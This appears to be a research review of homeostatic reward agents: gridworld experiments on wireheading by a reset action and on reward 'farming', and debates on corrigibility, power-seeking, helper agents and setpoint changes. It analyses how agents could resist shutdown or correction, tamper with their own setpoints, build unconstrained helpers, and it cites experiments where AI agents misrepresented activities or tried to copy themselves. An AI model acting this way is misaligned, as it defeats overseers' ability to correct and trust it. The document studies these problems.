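| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 60% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 82% |
| No reset available | 20 of 20 | 90% |

A penalty of 0.1 for each press of the reset was enough for all 20 runs to succeed, though the agents learned more slowly than those without a reset. Metoyer had predicted that only 3 runs would succeed. On a simplified grid, he calculated that the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, so the learner's behaviour changed somewhere between a penalty just below that threshold and one well above it.

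The penalty for pressing reset may work by making random behaviour lose many points. Without the penalty, agents typically pressed reset about 39 times per episode. At 0.1 per press, that many presses would lose an agent 3.9 points, more than twice what it could earn by solving the puzzle. At 0.01 per press, it would lose only 0.39, less than the 0.75 available from its needs.

### Farming

An agent can also exploit a reward without directly altering its need levels. It can repeatedly drop the key and pick it up again, because each pick-up relieves a need. Metoyer calls this farming and distinguishes it from wireheading, since the agent does perform the action the designer chose to reward. He classified an agent as farming if it repeated a rewarded action more than five times per episode.

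Farming became more common in DoorKey as the needs grew faster. In runs with rescaling but no reset, no agent farmed at a growth rate of 1/160, while 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. None of the homeostatic agents farmed when rescaling was off. In KeyCorridor, agents repeatedly picked up the key early in training, but almost all stopped, and every run without the reset solved the puzzle.

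Farming, like the failure with the reset, earned the agents less than solving the task would have. An agent that keeps picking up the key satisfies one need while the other two rise towards 1. It ends with a drive of about 2, so its total reward from its needs is about 0.75 − 2 = −1.25. The farming agents that Metoyer examined earned between −1.54 and −1.27.

For comparison, he trained agents that got a fixed bonus for every pick-up and had no need to satisfy. All 20 farmed the bonus, averaging about 297 pick-ups and 77 points per episode. Under that reward, farming earns far more than solving the puzzle. The homeostatic cap removed this incentive, but some agents still farmed.

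### How far the result extends

Metoyer worked alone, with two small puzzles and one learning algorithm. The algorithm includes a small bonus for varied behaviour, and he did not test whether changing this bonus would help agents whose choices stayed nearly random. Because of a bug in his code, the agents also got no reward for opening doors during the first episode in each of the 16 parallel copies of the puzzle. He can't tell how much this affected training, but it doesn't affect the cap.

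He recorded his predictions before each main round of experiments, but the dates are self-reported. The experiments did not support 9 of his 23 hypotheses, including the prediction that farming would persist in KeyCorridor. The main result is much firmer, because the difference between agents with and without the reset was large in both puzzles. He wrote the proof and checked the layouts after the experiments finished, which doesn't weaken the proof. However, the checks cover only a sample of layouts and assume an agent that can see the whole grid, while the trained agents saw only part of it.

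The experiments show that capping the reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn its task. They don't show that capped rewards usually fail, since the same reward helped agents learn DoorKey when they had no reset. Metoyer did not test an uncapped reward with a reset, so the experiments can't show whether it would have done better.

The best policy in these puzzles solves the task only because finishing it earns a separate reward. If an agent were rewarded for drive reduction alone and could reset its needs without penalty, it would do best to reset them at every step. A robot rewarded this way that could reset its battery reading would have no reason to visit the charger, and its battery would run out while the reading still showed full.

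The cap also depends on how the designer calculates the reward. It holds when every rise in drive lowers the agent's reward, but not when the reward comes from a mistaken estimate, as with saccharin, or includes a bonus for taste. Penalizing tampering has a limit too, because a designer can't penalize a way of changing the gauge that only the agent has found. Metoyer could penalize the reset because it was a known action.

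## Is a homeostatic agent safer or easier to correct than a maximiser?

A limit on an agent's reward doesn't limit what the agent will do to earn it. An agent that needs 100 paperclips might buy or steal them. If someone tries to switch it off when it has 99, it might let them or resist. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people change its goals or shut it down through the channels set up for that purpose. Supporters of homeostatic agents argue that limited goals give an agent less reason to do harm or resist correction.

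### The case for goals that end

Pihlakas makes this argument in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, an essay that draws on his blog posts from 2017 and 2018. He suggests scoring an agent with a weighted sum of squares, where goal i has a level hᵢ, a setpoint h*ᵢ and a weight wᵢ:

score = −Σᵢ wᵢ(hᵢ − h*ᵢ)².

Under this rule, an agent can't make up for neglecting one goal by overdoing another. Suppose food and water both have a setpoint of 10 and a weight of 1. An agent with 20 units of food and no water scores −200, while an agent with 10 of each scores 0. A plain sum would give both agents 20. The same formula can include safety goals. For example, the number of people harmed could have a setpoint of zero.

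An agent with a target of 100 paperclips can stop once it has made them, if its other needs are met. Pihlakas expects this to limit the damage from mistakes, because the agent doesn't keep looking for ways to improve a finished job. He also wants caution to have a limit, because an agent could otherwise spend all its resources checking that it had never harmed anyone.

The setpoint also limits how much the agent can gain from any plan. A maximiser that gets a point per paperclip gains a million points from a plan that makes a million more. If a homeostatic agent has a setpoint of 100 paperclips and loses points equal to the square of its shortfall, it can gain only 1 point when it has 99 paperclips, but 10,000 points when it has none. Suppose damage to other people's property has a setpoint of zero and the same weight. The agent with 99 paperclips is then willing to do less than 1 unit of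 damage to get the last one, while the agent with none is willing to do almost 100 units to get them all.

The designer could raise the weight on damage to 10,000, so that even the agent with no paperclips would cause less than 1 unit of damage. But the agent with 99 would then abandon its work to avoid causing a hundredth of a unit. Pihlakas acknowledges that such scores have an upper limit but no lower one, and that someone could manipulate an agent by pushing one of its levels far from its setpoint. The stakes are therefore low only while the agent is near all its setpoints.

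Pihlakas also expects homeostatic agents to accept new setpoints. The designer builds them on the assumption that targets may change, so they have little reason to plan far ahead, and an agent at rest has no strong reason to prevent a new task. He would add goals such as being agreeable and not harming the operators. These would work as a partial off switch, though the agent could still offer honest counterarguments. He describes these ideas as general principles whose details still need work and testing.

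### A mild agent with a ruthless helper

Byrnes objects that a mild agent may build a strong optimiser to serve it. His example is an agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It won't build a fortress around the bin to improve its chances slightly, but it could rent a server, copy its own code and delete the part that makes it lazy. The copy would work tirelessly to raise the probability of success from 99.99 per cent to 99.9999 per cent. Byrnes compares this to a person in debt who takes a stimulant to hold down a desk job.

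Having several needs doesn't remove the problem, in his view, because the agent can eat lunch while its copy builds the fortress.

Pihlakas agrees that this could happen, but disputes that the agent would lose nothing by it. He argues that the main agent remains responsible for what its helper does, and that a properly built helper would share the main agent's needs and stop improving the walls when something else mattered more. He adds that people usually order paperclips to take them away, so nobody needs the number in the bin to stay at 100. He regards homeostasis as necessary for a safe agent, but not sufficient.

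Whether his reply works depends on what the agent's score includes. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the paperclips disappear, which would raise the agent's drive by 10,000. A fortress reduces the chance to 0.01 per cent and so saves 99 points on average. If building it takes 500 points of the agent's own effort, the agent won't build it. If launching a helper to build it takes only 5 points of effort, the agent will launch one. Now suppose the 500 points are instead for the land and steel a fortress uses and the disruption it causes, and the agent's score counts these whoever builds it. Using a helper then doesn't avoid the 500 points, so the agent neither builds a fortress nor launches a helper.

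Laziness is a poor safeguard, because an agent can delegate work. Needs that measure effects on the world work better, but only for effects that the designer included and the agent can predict. One commenter on Pihlakas's essay recommended the approach for agents that have roughly human intelligence and speed and can't make many copies of themselves.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead keeps obedience to the off switch separate from the reward for the task. Without this separation, as in Pihlakas's sum, a hungry agent will ignore a shutdown command if doing so adds 50 points to the drive but eating first removes 64. Nayebi also requires any helpers that an agent creates to respect shutdown. He proves a limit on the probability of a safety violation for agents that create helpers, provided that the errors in learning and planning are small. Pihlakas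 warns that putting one goal strictly ahead of the rest can cause extreme losses in the others, so the designer has to choose carefully which goal goes first.

### Can an agent that settles for enough still seek power?

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any outcome above some threshold instead of looking for the best one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that satisficing doesn't remove a general tendency to keep options open, so a satisficer may not be safer than a maximiser.

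Their example is the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them, so a maximiser goes right in the other four.

A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5 has two acceptable outcomes in each of the six cases. Death is one of them in four cases, and the satisficer then chooses it half the time. Its average chance of death is therefore one third, the same as the maximiser's. Both agents survive more often than they die because survival leads to more outcomes than death does.

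Turner and Tadepalli call the underlying property retargetability. Roughly, if an agent has goals that make it choose the smaller set of outcomes, changing those goals can make it choose the larger one. Turner has extended the argument to agents that prefer plans whose expected score is closest to a target.

The theorem counts possible goals, and doesn't give the probability that a real designer will choose a dangerous one. It also applies only if the rearranged goals are among those the agent could have had, and setpoints for food and company can't express every ordering of outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli add that a trained agent may not pursue its reward function. Turner also doubts that the argument applies to the real behaviour that people call satisficing. The result refutes the claim that settling for enough is safe in itself, but it doesn't show that homeostatic agents will seek power.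 Whether they will depends on what their particular needs give them reason to do.

### Holding a level for ever

Unlike an agent that has to make 100 paperclips, an agent that has to keep its food level at 10 can't finish, because the level keeps falling. Even when the agent is full, its expected future drive depends on whether it will find food later.

Suppose a full agent's supply has a probability q of failing for good at each step, after which its drive stays at 36. The average future drive, with later steps discounted as in Keramati and Gutkin's theorem, is

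36q / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

| Chance of failure per step | Average future drive, γ = 0.9 | Average future drive, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3 | 18.1 |
| 0.5% | 1.7 | 12.0 |
| 0.01% | 0.04 | 0.36 |

With γ = 0.99, halving a 1 per cent risk is worth about 6 points to an agent that currently lacks nothing, so it may store food, guard its supply or keep competitors away. Removing a risk of 0.01 per cent is worth only 0.36 points, so the agent won't go further if doing so would lose it more than that. A maximiser that gets a point per meal would gain from every additional source of food, however secure the existing ones were. The homeostatic agent still has an incentive to gather resources, but a weaker one. Pihlakas also accepts that money and protection against future risks can remain open-ended goals, and relies on diminishing returns to restrain them.

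The agent may also have a reason to protect itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that an agent's goals favour continued operation when the value of continuing exceeds the value of stopping. For a homeostatic agent, whether this holds depends on how the designer treats the end of its life. Suppose a hungry agent has a drive of 36 and a full one has a drive of 0, and both expect an average future drive of 4 if they continue indefinitely. The table shows how much each would gain by continuing instead of accepting immediate shutdown.

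| Reward | Hungry agent | Full agent |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for drive at each step until shutdown | −4 | −4 |
| Drive reduction until shutdown | +32 | −4 |
| Drive reduction, with 100 points subtracted at shutdown | +132 | +96 |

Under the plain drive-reduction reward, a full agent has no reason to resist shutdown, as Pihlakas suggests, but a hungry agent that expects to eat does. A designer may need to add a penalty for dying so that the agent looks after itself. If that penalty also applies when a person switches the agent off, both full and hungry agents have a strong reason to resist. The designer could exempt authorised shutdowns, but an agent about to starve might then provoke someone into switching it off to avoid the 100-point penalty.

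An agent doesn't need a body to have an incentive to avoid being shut down. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, discusses experiments by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which AI agents resisted deactivation, misrepresented their activities or, in some cases, tried to copy themselves to other machines. Chin attributes this to the agents pursuing goals, having tools and understanding their situation, not to a survival instinct. The experiments used adversarial settings, so they don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. A need for energy would give an agent another reason to keep running, besides its task.

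### Would a vulnerable machine care about others?

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as an overarching goal. They propose self-regulating machines with soft, sensitive bodies, and suggest that such machines might come to care about what they do.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, 2025) extends this idea to caring for others. It begins with an agent that could be damaged by anything in its environment and can't recover from death. To stay within safe limits for as long as possible, the agent should increase its control over everything that affects those limits. The paper measures this control by empowerment, the same quantity that could keep an agent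 pressing buttons in Belikov's example. A dead agent has zero empowerment because its actions no longer change anything.

This looks like an argument for seeking power, and Christov-Moore and colleagues recognise that such agents might restrict one another. They reply that restricting others is often a mistake in the long run, since agents that share resources and information can reach more possible futures together than apart. If an agent depends on others, keeping them able to act also protects its own options. They also suggest that an agent with imperfect control over its own body has no sharp boundary between itself and the rest of the world, so it may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

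The argument depends on the agent needing its partners. This need gives it no reason to protect someone who is weak, unreliable or in its way, and a very capable agent may need few people. Christov-Moore and colleagues offer a framework for studying the question but report no experimental results.

The experiments in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* count against the idea that vulnerability is enough to make agents help each other. In its two-dimensional field, each mobile agent had a 1 in 2,000 chance per step of an accident that left it unable to move. It then had about 300 steps before its energy ran out, unless its partner fed it. Both agents used the same learned policy, so if one learned to help, the other would too. Yet they learned to help only when the designers added the partner's drive to each agent's own. A longer planning horizon or more frequent accidents might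 have changed this.

There is better evidence that vulnerability can help with learning. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and let the digits it processed speed up or slow down its learning. This network adapted better than an ordinary one when the correct labels changed over time, especially when they changed quickly. The experiment didn't test whether the network would accept correction or look after anyone.

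### Simple loops that steer complex learners

Beren Millidge, one of the researchers behind reward bases, is optimistic for a different reason. In people, fairly simple loops, mainly in the hypothalamus, adjust the goals of a large and flexible learning system so that it reliably seeks food when the body runs short and stops when the body has had enough. Since even insects have such loops, Millidge concludes that there must be simple learning algorithms whose goals an outside controller can change during operation, without retraining. Reward bases are one candidate for such an algorithm.

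He would like designers to use such controls for more than hunger. A controller could correct a reward that turned out to be wrong, limit how hard the agent pursues any goal, or stop it from acting when it is very uncertain about what people want.

Millidge raises serious caveats to his own argument. People with bulimia satisfy some of their hunger by eating, but then vomit and absorb few of the calories. Severe depression seems to stop mood from returning to normal. Millidge thinks many people would remove the loops that make pleasure fade if they could, and he isn't sure that homeostatic control would survive in an agent able to modify itself. He also says the evidence that similar methods will work in large artificial networks is speculative.

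The argument shows that a simple controller can steer a complex learner that has little access to the controller. People can't easily edit their hypothalamus, but an artificial agent might be able to edit the file that contains its setpoints. Even people find indirect ways to change what they find rewarding. *Reward Function Design* describes people who take disulfiram to make alcohol unpleasant, or naltrexone to block the effects of opioids, because they have learned to see addiction as bad. This is admirable in a patient, but an agent that changed its own rewards would be hard for a designer to predict.

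Seth Herd, who has built models of human decision-making, replied to Millidge that an adjustable goal helps only whoever controls the agent. He argued that a capable agent that becomes independent will pursue whatever it wants, and that having several goals makes those wants more complicated but no safer. Herd also considers people a poor standard, since on average they are only barely aligned with one another's interests, and sociopaths are even less aligned.

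Millidge answered that people are very well aligned with their basic needs, which they rarely manage to ignore. In his view, they are less reliable about morality because the brain has no equally direct drive for it. This suggests that a designer should build in a direct need for anything important rather than hope it will follow from the others. His reply doesn't address Herd's point about who controls the settings.

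### Who gains when a setpoint changes?

Suppose an agent's food level is 10, its current setpoint, and its designer wants to lower the setpoint to 6. The drive is the square of the gap between the food level and the setpoint, and the food level falls by 1 per step if the agent doesn't eat.

If the agent judges the future by its present setpoint, it will treat the change as a lasting deficit. Once its level has settled at 6, its drive by the old standard will be 16 at every step. Preventing the change is worth 15.7 points with γ = 0.99 and 4.6 with γ = 0.5. A lower γ therefore weakens the incentive to resist but doesn't remove it, and it also makes the agent worse at preparing for shortages. Knowing that setpoints may change doesn't help by itself, because an agent that expects a change can try to prevent it.

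If the designer instead scores each step by the setpoint in force at that step, the agent is only briefly too full. Its drive is 9, then 4, then 1, then 0, and with γ = 0.99 the agent loses only 0.14 points from the change. But the agent now has a reason to change its own setpoint. At food 4 and setpoint 10, it could cut its drive from 36 to 0 by lowering the setpoint to 4. It could get nearly the same reward by eating if food were close, so the incentive is strongest when food is hard to find, which is also when lowering the setpoint would be most dangerous.

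A designer might try to remove this incentive by rewarding only changes in the food level and ignoring the jump in drive when a setpoint moves. The agent then gains nothing from moving the setpoint to the current food level, but it does gain from moving the setpoint further away and closing the gap again. A reward that ignores growing hunger has the same fault.

Compensation avoids both problems. When the setpoint changes, the designer adjusts the agent's reward by the difference between the total reward it could expect before the change and the total it can expect afterwards. The agent then neither gains nor loses from the change, whoever makes it. This method requires accurate value estimates, and it gives the agent no reason to keep the means of correction working.

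Hudson offers another solution, which would apply to nearly any goal. The agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could effortlessly prevent all updates to its goals, and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Suppose gathering food would bring 5 points, and blocking the designer first would take 1 point of effort. The agent already predicts the reward for gathering food as if no update will happen, so blocking the designer adds nothing and lowers the total to 4. The agent must also be myopic, meaning that it doesn't choose actions to raise its later predictions.

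| How the agent scores the future | When the designer lowers the setpoint from 10 to 6 | When the agent can change the setpoint itself |
|---|---|---|
| By the setpoint at the time of the decision | Gains 15.7 by resisting | No reason to change it |
| By the setpoint in force at each step | Gains 0.14 by resisting | Gains by moving it to the present level |
| By the setpoint in force, ignoring the jump | Gains 15.9 by accepting | Gains by moving it away and closing the gap |
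| With full compensation | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| By Hudson's rule | No reason to resist | Reason not to change it |

Hudson reports that the method produced corrigible behaviour in gridworlds and in language models whose instructions included it. The tests did not involve setpoints for bodily needs, so we don't yet know how well a myopic agent would keep meeting those needs.

All these incentives depend on the agent being able to foresee the change and do something about it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an agent's preference, in an idealised model, for continuing is not the same as a working attempt to defeat a control. An agent that learned by trial and error, with setpoints that never changed during training, may have learned nothing about such changes. This ignorance protects the designer only until the agent can plan well enough to work out the consequences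 of a change.

An agent that is interrupted during training might also learn to avoid the places where people stop it. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning algorithms can avoid this problem, though the guarantee holds only in the limit of long training. The paper also describes a disagreement about how training affects more capable agents. Paul Christiano argues that a roughly corrigible agent will tend to correct its own remaining faults, while Joe Carlsmith leaves open whether training will produce agents that protect their goals by deception. This question is still unresolved, including for agents with homeostatic rewards.

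### What a designer can adjust

A designer can influence a homeostatic agent by changing its setpoints, its weights, how fast its levels fall and what it can sense. Researchers have varied most of these, usually to see how well agents survive or learn.

| Control | Likely effect | Side effect | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoints | A lower target makes the agent stop sooner | It may resist or tamper, or return to the old target out of habit | Dulberg and colleagues tried several setpoints, each fixed for an agent's whole life |
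| Weights | A higher weight makes the agent attend to that need first | It may neglect another need that can kill it | Yoshida and colleagues varied the weights of two nutrients, and some animals died |
| Depletion rates | Slower depletion gives longer rests and less urgency | The agent gets less practice with shortages | Metoyer varied the rates, and faster growth of needs led to more farming |
| Sensing | Better gauges help the agent respond to the right need | An agent that can see its own settings may learn how to change them | Grimbly and colleagues varied gauge accuracy, and *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* varied whether agents could sense a partner's energy |

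These controls depend on each other. For example, a designer who wants a robot to help a partner has to let it sense the partner's need and give that need some weight. The designer also has only partial control over depletion rates, because a robot's motors use energy regardless of the reward formula.

*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes a further weight, λ, which sets how much the agent's internal needs count against its task. If a job earns 5 points but adds 2 points of internal strain, the agent will do it when λ is below 2.5 and refuse when λ is higher. A high λ protects a robot's body but may also make it refuse work that people urgently need.

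The same framework lets need levels change how randomly the agent acts. Suppose one action is worth 1 point more than another, and the agent chooses each with probability proportional to e^(value/τ). With τ = 1, it takes the better action 73 per cent of the time. A "conservative" design lowers τ when the agent is in difficulty, and at τ = 0.5 this rises to 88 per cent. An "active-search" design raises τ, and at τ = 2 it falls to 62 per cent. Searching more widely may help an agent that is short of food find some, but it also makes the agent least predictable when its needs are furthest from being met. The conservative design seems the better default for a robot near people, with a call for help when its usual methods fail.

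None of the tests in the table measured whether an agent would accept correction. Researchers could test this by adapting Metoyer's method. They could announce a setpoint change a few steps in advance and give the agent an action that blocks it, then vary the scoring rule, the penalty for blocking and the agent's hunger at the time of the announcement. If the calculations above are right, agents that plan with their present setpoint should accept a penalty to block the change, and agents with full compensation should not.
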